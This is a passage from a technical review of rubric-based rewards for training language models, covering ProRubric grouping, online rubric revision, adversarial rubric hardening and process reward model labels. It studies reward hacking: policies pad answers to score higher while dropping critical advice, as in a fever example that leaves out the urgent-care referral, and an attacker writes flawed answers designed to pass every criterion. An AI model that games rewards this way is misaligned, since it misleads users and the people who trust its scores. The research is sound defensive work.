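*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up the criterion scores. The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from RubricHub in three separate runs, with the usual weighted sum as the reward. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then graded the trained policies on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a smaller set of physician-consensus criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user.

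Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. A trained policy answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria. One of those criteria is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the parent from seeking care.

In a weighted sum, a criterion is worth the same however hard it is to meet. Judging how urgent a case is takes clinical reasoning, whereas a reminder about fluids takes almost none. Suppose a parent writes that a two-month-old has a fever, which at that age needs urgent medical assessment. An invented rubric for this case has one critical criterion of weight 1.0 and six others of weight 0.3:

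| Criterion | Weight | Focused answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to seek urgent care | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lists danger signs | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Asks about other symptoms | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Advises on feeding | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Advises on clothing | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains what causes fever | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains how to use a thermometer | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | **2.8** | **1.6 / 2.8 = 0.57** | **1.8 / 2.8 = 0.64** |

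The padded answer scores higher even though it omits the one instruction that matters. The critical criterion has more than three times the weight of any other, but four easy criteria together outweigh it.

The researchers checked for this incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9, and recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Those last two changes were within the noise, since a paraphrase with the same meaning changed the reward by 1.1 points.

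These figures show both omission and offsetting. The needless test did not lower the score because no criterion forbade it, which is omission. The key advice counted for little in the score because it was one item on a long list, which is an example of offsetting. Developers can run the same check on their own rubrics with a few thousand judge calls.

### Grouping the criteria

ProRubric, the method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, makes related criteria stand or fall together. In the fever example, the first three criteria could form a group about urgency, with a weight of 1.6. The two on feeding and clothing form a home-care group, and the last two a background group, each with a weight of 0.6. A group now counts only if the answer meets all its criteria:

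| Group | Weight | Focused answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Home care | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Background | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | **2.8** | **1.6 / 2.8 = 0.57** | **1.2 / 2.8 = 0.43** |

The order is now right. Listing danger signs used to earn a fixed 0.3. Now it earns the group's full 1.6 if the answer meets all the other criteria in the group, and nothing otherwise. In general, the expected gain from meeting a criterion is its group's share of the total weight multiplied by the probability that the answer meets all the other criteria in the group.

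ProRubric has a language model sort each rubric into two to five such groups, following the stages of care, and rewrite each group as a paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, a condition that fails the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. The language model does this once per prompt, before training. During training, the judge gives every rollout a pass or fail on each paragraph. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

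For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric sorted 32 criteria into four groups. The weights were 59 for recognising an emergency, 118 for possible causes, 36 for expected tests and 20 for clear communication. Rewards still add up across groups, so an answer that missed the emergency could earn up to 75% of the total.

### Ruling out other causes

The researchers changed other parts of the training to see whether something besides the sum explained the loss. The figures for each trained policy are averages over three runs.

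| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, shorter response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, critical criteria reweighted | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall rating from the full list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
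| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Shortening the answers by 42% barely changed appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. The KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, restored most of the lost appropriateness but eliminated about two-thirds of the gain in coverage. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost and slightly increased coverage.

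The reweighting result is harder to reconcile with the fever example. The researchers tripled the weights of critical criteria and removed the weight from duplicates and formatting, but this didn't help. In the example, tripling the critical weight would have put the focused answer first. The difference may be because GRPO compares rollouts within a group. If every rollout fails the critical criterion, its weight doesn't affect the comparison, and the easy criteria still decide which rollout scores highest.

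Scores also fell under other evaluators, though by different amounts. GPT-5.6-luna ranked the policies in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the scores it gave fell by about 19 points, from 33.7 to 14.4. Scores from Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, fell by only 8.2 points. The training judge may therefore have been too lenient towards long answers, and some of the loss attributed to the sum could be judge error. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts matched those of physicians about as well as physicians' verdicts matched each other, with a balanced F1 of 0.62 against 0.65.

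Strict all-or-nothing groups were unnecessary. A version of ProRubric with four levels of credit per group reached 36.3, and a single overall rating with no groups did as well as ProRubric. In all of these rewards, no criterion earns a fixed amount on its own. In NAVER's experiment, an overall rating also roughly halved the length of the answers, but here it shortened them by less than a tenth.

### What grouping costs

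Grouping discards partial credit. Suppose a third answer to the fever question tells the parent to seek urgent care and lists danger signs, but doesn't ask about other symptoms. It scores 1.3/2.8, or 0.46, under the weighted sum but zero under the grouped reward, the same as an empty answer and less than the padded answer's 0.43. So a badly chosen group can still score a padded answer above a better one, which is the problem grouping was meant to solve.

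Rewards also become sparser. A policy that meets each criterion half the time, independently of the others, meets all three criteria in a group one time in eight. All eight rollouts for a prompt will then fail that group 34% of the time. If all seven criteria are in one group, all eight rollouts will fail 94% of the time, and when they do, GRPO has nothing to learn from. In the medical experiments, a one-group version of ProRubric gave identical rewards in 63% to 66% of cases. Its appropriateness matched the full method's, but its coverage was lower, at 33.5.

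Pass-or-fail scoring creates ties even without grouping. When Fan and colleagues replaced their judge's graded scores with pass or fail, the reward ranked only 31.4% of response groups entirely correctly, down from 75.3%.

A veto is a narrower remedy. Yu and colleagues set the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers questions about images, a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the final answer and for every positive criterion. With a veto on the urgent-care criterion alone, the three fever answers would get 0.57, 0.46 and 0, in the right order. But one mistaken verdict is then enough to set an answer's reward to zero, and if no rollout passes the critical criterion, every rollout gets zero.

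*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a softer version. A language model marks which criteria depend on which, and the reward gives less credit for a criterion when the judge doubts that the one it depends on is met. For example, suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.9 that an answer explains the dose, but only 0.1 that the dose is right. If a strong dependency keeps 20% of the credit when the dose is wrong, the explanation earns 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25, instead of 0.9.

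With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy, this method scored 62.9 on 500 HealthBench conversations, against 56.7 for the weighted sum. Removing the credit entirely whenever a prerequisite failed scored 54.6, worse than the sum. Lv and colleagues used an eight-billion-parameter judge in training, and under a strict rule, each of its mistakes can remove valid credit for other criteria. How much strictness helps probably depends on how reliable the judge is, so their result is compatible with the success of plain grouping.

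### The remaining shortfall

ProRubric raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8, but the untrained model scored 54.1. With Qwen3-8B, the weighted sum scored 29.5, ProRubric 45.8 and the untrained model 62.5. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this a trade-off, because the untrained model's cautious answers leave out much of what the coverage criteria require. A user who needs the right decision may still be better off with the untrained model.

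ProRubric's answers were still three times as long as the base model's, which is consistent with its reward adding up scores across groups. Adding a mild KL penalty raised appropriateness to 48.0, with coverage at 30.5, and shortened the answers to about 4,900 characters. The same penalty with the weighted sum gave 27.9 for appropriateness and 27.7 for coverage.

Early stopping would have helped less than it does with a weak judge. When the researchers retrained the policies and saved more checkpoints, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps. ProRubric's policy was still at 50.3 after 50 steps but ended at 35.3.

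### When judges without a rubric disagree

Much of the evidence that answers got worse comes from judges that are not given a rubric, and these judges can disagree sharply. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two such judges compared answers from the base model and the weighted-sum policy in four domains. The table shows how often each judge preferred the base model, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

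| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, the two judges reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same answers. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less focused. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded separate qualities, at most 1% of the trained policy's answers it had preferred passed a criterion against redundancy, compared with 35% to 42% of the base model's answers. It preferred these answers despite judging nearly all of them redundant, while GPT-5.6-luna, given the same instructions, gave redundancy more weight.

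Whether the science policy got worse therefore depends on how much a reader values breadth over focus. A researcher surveying a field might agree with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The medical result is firmer because both judges preferred the base model to the weighted-sum policy. They disagreed again when comparing the base model with ProRubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the base model in 33.1% of decided medical comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 80.2%.

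The wording of the judge's prompt also affects the results. Ryu and colleagues repeated some of their comparisons with a different prompt. One variant of FORK, which used precision criteria written before training, beat the base model 20.7% of the time with the first prompt and 88.6% with the second. They did not repeat the comparison for the weighted-sum policy, so its 3.1% may partly reflect the first prompt.

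Human comparisons are less common. Annotators for Lv and colleagues compared 250 pairs of answers without knowing which method had produced each one. Excluding ties, they preferred the dependency-based policy's answer to the weighted-sum policy's in 72.9% of pairs. They judged how well the answers fit the rubric, not whether they were medically correct, and did not compare either policy's answers with the base model's.

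### How far each explanation goes

One experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* lets us directly compare omission and offsetting. The researchers added a single criterion to every medical rubric, both with and without ProRubric's grouping. The criterion required the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking.

| Appropriateness | Original criteria | One criterion added |
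|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the missing criterion recovered 8.2 points and grouping recovered 10.8. Doing both recovered 17.1, close to the sum of the two, so they seem to fix largely separate problems. Even together, these problems don't explain 11 of the 28 points lost in medicine.

The comparison probably overstates the case for omission, because the added criterion closely resembles the physicians' criteria used as the test. That criterion also had an unusually large weight, between a fifth and a half of the original criteria's combined weight, which may be why it helped when the two general criteria tested by Ryu and colleagues did not.

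The balance differs in other domains. In science, where criteria often require a full derivation, naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 tests, so mentions alone gained little reward. On a separate appropriateness scale used to compare domains, the weighted sum lowered the science policy's score by 11.2 points. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered at most 3.2 of those points, while ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5. In writing, the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16.0 points, and neither omission nor offsetting explains the increase.

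## Can the criteria be revised while the model trains?

During training, the model keeps producing responses that the rubric's writers never saw, which can expose gaps in the rubric. Some methods therefore use the model's latest responses to revise the criteria during training. Others look for gaps before training by testing the rubric on strong or deliberately flawed responses.

### Why a fixed rubric loses value

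A criterion that every rollout meets has no effect under GRPO, so easy criteria stop mattering first. *RARE* (2026) found that the share of initial criteria that had given all eight rollouts full credit at least once grew throughout training, and faster towards the end. The researchers also split a run at each of three checkpoints into one branch that kept the old rubric and one that used a revised rubric. After 20 more steps on the same data, the branch with the revised rubric produced better output on fixed measures in all three cases.

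During training, new faults appear that no criterion covers. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on a single request for a survey article, and some of the model's responses contained Python code.

A fixed rubric can also miss improvements. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, with nine points for saying that limewater turns milky. A response gets full marks whether it adds something useful or an irrelevant fact, so the reward doesn't train the policy to favor the useful addition.

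### Criteria from pairs of responses

Rezaei and colleagues' method, OnlineRubrics, writes new criteria at every training step. For each prompt:

1. The current policy writes eight responses. A comparison policy, either the base model or the policy from the previous step, writes eight more.
2. o3-mini reads them in pairs, one from each policy, and looks for differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover.
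3. It turns these differences into weighted criteria and merges duplicates, which leaves about eight.
4. The judge scores the rollouts on the original and new criteria together.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 everyday prompts with human-written rubrics. The rubric score in the table measures how well responses to prompts kept out of training meet human-written criteria only. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the policy's response to another model's.

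| Criteria used in training | Rubric score | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Plus a fixed general checklist | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Plus criteria from pairs (base model) | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
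| Plus criteria from pairs (previous step) | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Criteria drawn from pairs of responses raised AlpacaEval scores by about 8 points, but by only 2.4 to 3.5 points after adjusting for length, so longer responses probably account for much of the gain. In a separate run on science and mathematics prompts, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 36.2% with human-written criteria and at most 38.1% with criteria drawn from pairs, a difference of about four questions out of 198.

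Rezaei and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why adding criteria should help. They prove that if true quality is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric omits some of them, the error in the policy update is at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit, but the proof doesn't cover adding a wrong one.

In its limewater example, the paper treats the remark that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide as a useful addition, but sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. The prompt tells o3-mini to base every new criterion on one of the responses and not on its own knowledge, so the rubric can end up rewarding a confident mistake by the policy.

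### Rules for exploits seen in training

Shao and colleagues built DR Tulu-8B, a research agent that searches the web and writes reports with citations, on the open model Qwen3-8B. Before training, GPT-4.1 reads search results for each question and writes a set of criteria that applies throughout training. During training, GPT-4.1 reads all the rollouts for a question, including what they found, and writes up to five more criteria. Positive criteria reward strengths or facts that the rubric doesn't yet cover, and negative ones penalise faults such as stray code or copying sources word for word to make citations look accurate.

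To keep the list short, the method drops any added criterion on which all rollouts score the same, ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores, and keeps only the top few. This ranking may favor criteria that the policy has begun to exploit, as the *Rubric Dropout* experiments suggested. The method also drops the rule against copying sources once no rollout breaks it, so GPT-4.1 has to write the rule again if the copying returns.

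Removing the added criteria lowered the average over several benchmarks by up to 2 points in runs of 2,500 steps, and the gap was widening. That is small compared with the roughly 11 points gained in the full, longer run of reinforcement learning. Search results helped even without revision. About half of the criteria written using search results named a specific fact the report should contain, compared with 22% of those written from the model's memory.

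### Accuracy among the best responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out which mistakes in a reward do the most harm. If training with a penalty for drifting from the base policy reaches its optimum, the new probability of a response y is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the probability of response y under the base policy, r(y) is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, if two responses are equally likely under the base policy, one that scores 1.0 ends up about 148 times as likely as one that scores 0.5, so the trained policy depends almost entirely on which responses get the top scores.

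Suppose the base policy's responses are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, training with a perfect reward would produce an average response better than 90% of the base policy's. That figure would fall to 89.8% if the reward ranked the worse half of responses in reverse order, and to about 60% if it instead reversed the better half.

A rubric has to distinguish excellent responses from merely good ones. The base policy rarely writes excellent responses, so Zhang and colleagues took them from stronger models. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric, the judge scores a pool of responses, and GPT-4.1 compares the top two and adds criteria that separate them. The scoring and comparison then repeat. In one example, two responses about a patient with serious symptoms tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the response say urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis.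 The rubric is refined before training, so the method can't respond to faults that the policy develops only during training.

Qwen3-8B-Base was trained on 5,000 medical prompts with each version of the rubrics. The win rate compares each trained model's responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

| Responses used to refine the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
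| None | 21.7% | 30.0 |
| One pair from a weaker model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) | 22.4% | 29.1 |
| One pair from a stronger model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 26.5% | 31.6 |
| Four pairs from the stronger model | 31.4% | 33.5 |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 35.1 |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. The researchers used one model for both so that a mismatch between two models' preferences wouldn't affect the comparison, but this makes the HealthBench column more independent evidence than the win rates. In longer runs, policies trained on the unrefined rubrics peaked early and declined quickly. Refining the rubrics with varied strong responses delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

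The rubrics were still poor at the task that is decisive according to the theory. On pairs of responses from the stronger Qwen3-8B, the first rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 about which was better 40.3% of the time, and the refined ones at most 49.2%. Ties counted as errors, so these figures don't show that the rubrics were worse than guessing, but many excellent responses still received the same reward.

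### Attacking the rubric before the policy does

Strong responses show what a rubric fails to reward, and *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to find what it fails to penalise. The model acts as a policy that is hacking the reward and writes a response that should pass every criterion despite a serious flaw. For example, if the rubric for a question about France's capital checks only for "Paris", the model can answer "Paris" and add that the city is in Asia.

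The judge first confirms that the response gets full marks, and a separate model confirms that the flaw is real and serious. A repair model then revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the flawed response now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

Yang and colleagues measured how often each rubric gave the higher score to the better of two responses, averaged over nine test sets. This accuracy was 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt, 74.0% with the method from *Chasing the Tail*, and 77.1% with RubricArmor. When the attacker only described possible flaws without writing a response, accuracy was 71.7%, so asking a model to criticise its own rubric helped little. Policies trained on RubricArmor's rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. But an attacker that writes a handful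 of responses per prompt will miss some exploits that a policy finds over hundreds of training steps, and if the model that confirms flaws makes a mistake, it can add a bad criterion.

Repairs and additions can also fill a rubric with criteria that sound sensible but don't matter. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, test each proposed criterion on two pairs of synthetic responses. In one example, the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion calls for at least two separate reasoning steps.

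- **First pair:** A model writes a response that meets the criterion, then edits it as little as possible so that it doesn't. The edit removes the reasoning and leaves only "29", so the original wins.
- **Second pair:** The model writes the best response it can that breaks the criterion, such as "29 is the only option not divisible by 3". It then edits this response to use two steps. The two versions are equally good.

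A criterion is kept only if the response that meets it wins both comparisons, so this one is rejected. It would have been kept if only the first pair had been used, because the edit also made the response worse in other ways.

Judging responses also worked better than judging the wording of criteria. The researchers added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from HealthBench and asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash which version was better. It chose correctly 40% of the time when it compared the text of the rubrics and 91% of the time when it compared responses written to satisfy them. The full method ranked responses more accurately than *Chasing the Tail* on the nine test sets.

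### Training the rubric writer with the policy

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric generator as well as the policy. Both use the same Qwen3 model, each with its own small set of added weights. At each step, the policy writes several responses, the generator writes several rubrics, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scores every response with every rubric. A response's reward is its average score across the rubrics.

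The generator's reward has four equally weighted parts. The first three reward spread in the rubric's scores across responses, differences among its criteria, and similarity to a rubric that physicians wrote. The fourth measures how useful the rubric is for improving responses. The policy revises its responses using the new rubric, and this part of the reward is the improvement in their scores on the physicians' rubric.

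The researchers trained on 4,000 HealthBench conversations. These are the results for the four-billion-parameter model, where the first two columns give the percentage of available points and FollowBench the percentage of instructions followed in full:

| Criteria used in training | HealthBench Hard | Medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards* | MT-Bench, first turn (1–10) | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
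| None (base model) | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.82 | 47.8 |
| Physicians' rubrics, fixed | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
| OnlineRubrics | 8.0 | 38.7 | 6.40 | 23.7 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without physicians' rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |

Ding and colleagues found that OnlineRubrics did worse than fixed rubrics on three of the four tests, the opposite of Rezaei and colleagues' result. With an eight-billion-parameter model, it roughly matched fixed rubrics on HealthBench Hard (37.7 against 38.3). Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and the model that scored responses during training also graded the tests, so neither OnlineRubrics' disadvantage nor the size of EvoRubrics' lead is well established.

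### When a model writes its own criteria

The last row of the table is the clearest test of what happens without an outside standard. There, the generator earns reward when a revised response scores higher on the generator's own rubric. It can do this by writing criteria that are easy to satisfy in a revision, even if meeting them doesn't improve the response.

The policy still improved on HealthBench Hard, but it fell below the base model on the other three tests. The generator's accuracy also shifted on a benchmark that tests whether a model can identify which of two responses people prefer. It rose from 28.8% to 53.8% on safety questions but fell from 54.0% to 45.2% on instruction following. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the emphasis on safety in the medical training data. They call this version fully self-supervised, but DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, still gave every verdict,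 and a policy that also judged itself would have even less outside correction.

Shao and colleagues came closer to that case by replacing both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model from which DR Tulu started. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy had gained 13.0 points on a benchmark of literature reviews, but only 1.6, 0.7 and 0.1 on the other three benchmarks. The literature benchmark includes citation quality, which the training rewarded separately for the first 650 steps. The experiment shows that a policy can learn from its own starting model, but the evidence for broad improvement is weak.

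The general risk is that the criteria shift towards what the policy already does. A model that hasn't learned about a drug interaction won't write a criterion for it, and it may reward a false claim that it has learned. Having the model compare its own responses won't reveal a mistake that all of them contain.

Developers use outside evidence to limit this drift. OnlineRubrics keeps all the human-written criteria, and DR Tulu keeps the criteria based on its first search. With human preference labels, a developer can check that a revised rubric scores the preferred response higher. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) pauses the policy's training when too many groups of rollouts have nearly equal high scores, and trains the rubric generator on prompts each paired with a better and a worse response. A developer can also use a reference answer to find a false criterion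 like the one about limewater. On tasks with checkable answers, a developer can count how often the rubric ranks correct solutions above wrong ones, although rubrics are least needed for these tasks.

Preference labels also go out of date. If people compared only the base model's responses, their choices provide little information about the longer or stranger responses later in training. The standard remedy for preference models is to collect new labels during training, but Zhang and colleagues describe this as costly and slow.

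### Measuring progress when the rubric changes

Suppose a policy meets eight of ten equally weighted criteria, for a reward of 0.8. Every rollout meets five of the ten, and the developer replaces those five with harder criteria, of which the policy meets one. Its reward drops to 0.4, although its responses are the same. GRPO is unaffected, because it compares only rollouts scored on the same criteria at the same step. But the reward curve no longer shows whether the policy is improving.

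Rezaei and colleagues therefore measured progress on held-out prompts with human-written criteria that never changed, and *RARE* compared its branches on fixed measures. But a fixed test can miss improvements that its criteria don't cover. For example, if no criterion penalizes stray Python code, a method that removes the code won't score higher for doing so.

Comparing rewards between runs is even riskier, because each run's new criteria come from its own responses. Shao and colleagues trained one policy directly from Qwen3-8B and another from a version first trained on examples of good research. The first policy received a higher training reward, even on the criteria that stayed fixed, but did far worse on the benchmarks. Within a single run, higher reward usually went with better benchmark scores.

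## How is a single reasoning step given a score?

Most rubrics, whether fixed or revised during training, grade a whole response. A process reward needs a score for every step. That score can measure whether the step is right, given the steps before it (a correctness score), or how likely the solution is to reach the right answer from that point (a success score). *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers use the name process reward model (PRM) for both kinds of model.

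The earlier problem about a fraction equal to 2/5 shows how the two scores can differ. Suppose a rollout reaches x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 and squares both sides. The step is correct because the new equation follows from the old one. But the new equation has two solutions, 14 and 14/11, and only 14 solves the original problem, so the policy is more likely to give a wrong answer. Another rollout repeats the earlier slip and writes 5x = 6x − 7, which leads to x = 7. That step is wrong, but a policy that checks its answers would substitute 7, get 1/2 instead of 2/5, and look for the mistake. The success score could therefore stay high.

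The two kinds of score also combine differently. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being correct given the earlier ones, the whole solution has about a 60% chance of being correct (0.95¹⁰). Multiplying success scores makes no sense, because each already covers the rest of the solution. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) recommends using only the last success score to rate a whole solution.

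### Labels from people

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a school maths problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps counted as incorrect. A major mistake was either a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the answer, so the definition combined a step's correctness with its chance of leading to the answer. After discarding about a fifth of the data, mainly because some annotators often disagreed with others, the researchers had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

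They then used reward models to choose among 96 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter model. With the PRM, 14.1% of the final answers were wrong, compared with 14.8% for a reward model trained only on outcomes. Among the correct answers, 3.5% had faulty reasoning with the PRM and 4.4% with the outcome-trained model, a difference well within the disagreement between annotators. Surprisingly, the outcome-trained model's scores matched the human step labels better than they matched the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warned that this might be specific to their dataset, but later methods rely on a similar effect.

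PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues built at OpenAI, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Labellers saw the final answer but not a reference solution, because one might have biased them towards a particular method. They gave a step a positive label only if it was correct and made progress. They could give a neutral label to a valid but poor suggestion, such as squaring both sides. They stopped labelling a solution at the first wrong step.

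Because labels were expensive, the researchers mostly chose to label solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in each. In a simulation where a large PRM replaced the labellers, this selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful. On a set of recent science and maths exam questions, the final PRM picked a solution with the right answer 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for an outcome-trained reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models were trained on different data, but the PRM also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same data for both.

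People also make mistakes, especially on hard problems. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematics but still had to give them reference solutions, because the annotators hesitated over competition problems. Up to five annotators checked each solution, and the team discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed.

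### Labels from sampled continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with sampling. A model starts from a given step and writes several continuations, and a program checks their final answers. The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed. The hard label is 1 if any of them succeeds and 0 otherwise. Here is an example with eight continuations per step:

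| | Successful continuations | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step before the error | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Step with the error | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |

The soft label drops at the incorrect step, but the hard label still marks that step as good. The two successful continuations may have corrected the error, made a second error that cancelled it, or reproduced a memorized answer.

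Eight continuations give only a rough estimate. The standard error of a soft label is √(p(1 − p)/N), which is 0.15 for both steps in the table. The drop of 0.5 is a little over twice its own standard error of 0.22, so it is probably real, but a drop from six successes to five could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error of each label to 0.05 would take 75 continuations per step. Even with eight per step and only five steps per solution, Math-Shepherd's training set of about 440,000 solutions would need 17.6 million continuations. Wang and colleagues still considered this far cheaper than human labelling.

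A search can reduce the number of continuations needed. The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes OmegaPRM, which looks for the first error by divide and conquer. If the search halves the remaining steps each time, it can find the error in a ten-step solution with four tests, or 32 continuations. The search relies on continuations succeeding when they start before the error and failing when they start after it, but the example above shows that this does not always happen.

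More sampling makes the hard label worse at catching errors. If the policy has a 25% chance of recovering from a wrong step, at least one of four continuations succeeds 68% of the time, and at least one of eight succeeds 90% of the time. This fits what Wang and colleagues found when they labelled 160 steps by hand: with a 70-billion-parameter model writing the continuations, the hard labels were 86% accurate at four continuations and less accurate beyond that.

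Requiring more successes would catch more errors but would also mark correct steps as wrong in hard problems. If each continuation from a correct step has only a 5% chance of success, there is a 66% chance that all eight fail. Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs got worse as the threshold rose.

The 86% comes from school maths, where sampled labels work best. In ProcessBench, experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of the solutions that reached the correct answer to school problems, but in 51.8% of such solutions to the hardest competition problems. So on hard problems, where step labels would help most, a continuation that reaches the right answer is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

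Several methods are meant to reduce errors in sampled labels. *Athena* (2025) keeps only the labels that are the same whether a weak or a strong model writes the continuations, and *SCAN* (2025) treats the labels as noisy during training. Neither helps with proofs, because proofs have no final answer to compare. *LeanPRM* (2026) therefore bases its step labels on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs.

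### Testing PRMs on finding the first error

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to maths problems. For each solution, a model must find the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. The model's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on those without.

Zhang and colleagues used it to compare sources of labels, training the same seven-billion-parameter model on each. The last column gives results from a more common test, in which the PRM picks one of eight solutions and only that solution's final answer is checked.

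| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Sampled continuations (new data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model (same new data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were by far the best for finding errors, despite being the smallest dataset, but they did not score highest on best-of-8. None of the four PRMs beat a majority vote there, which reached 66.2%. Best-of-8 counts only the final answer, so a PRM can lose points by marking down solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. On ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and faulty reasoning, the PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels found the error 38.2% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. Math-Shepherd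 had reported that its labels beat PRM800K, but it tested them by choosing among solutions, so the two results are compatible.

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the judge and the sampled labels agreed on where the error was. Training on the remaining 40% or so of the data worked about as well as training on all of it with the judge's labels. A seven-billion-parameter PRM trained on a larger dataset, filtered the same way, scored 73.5.

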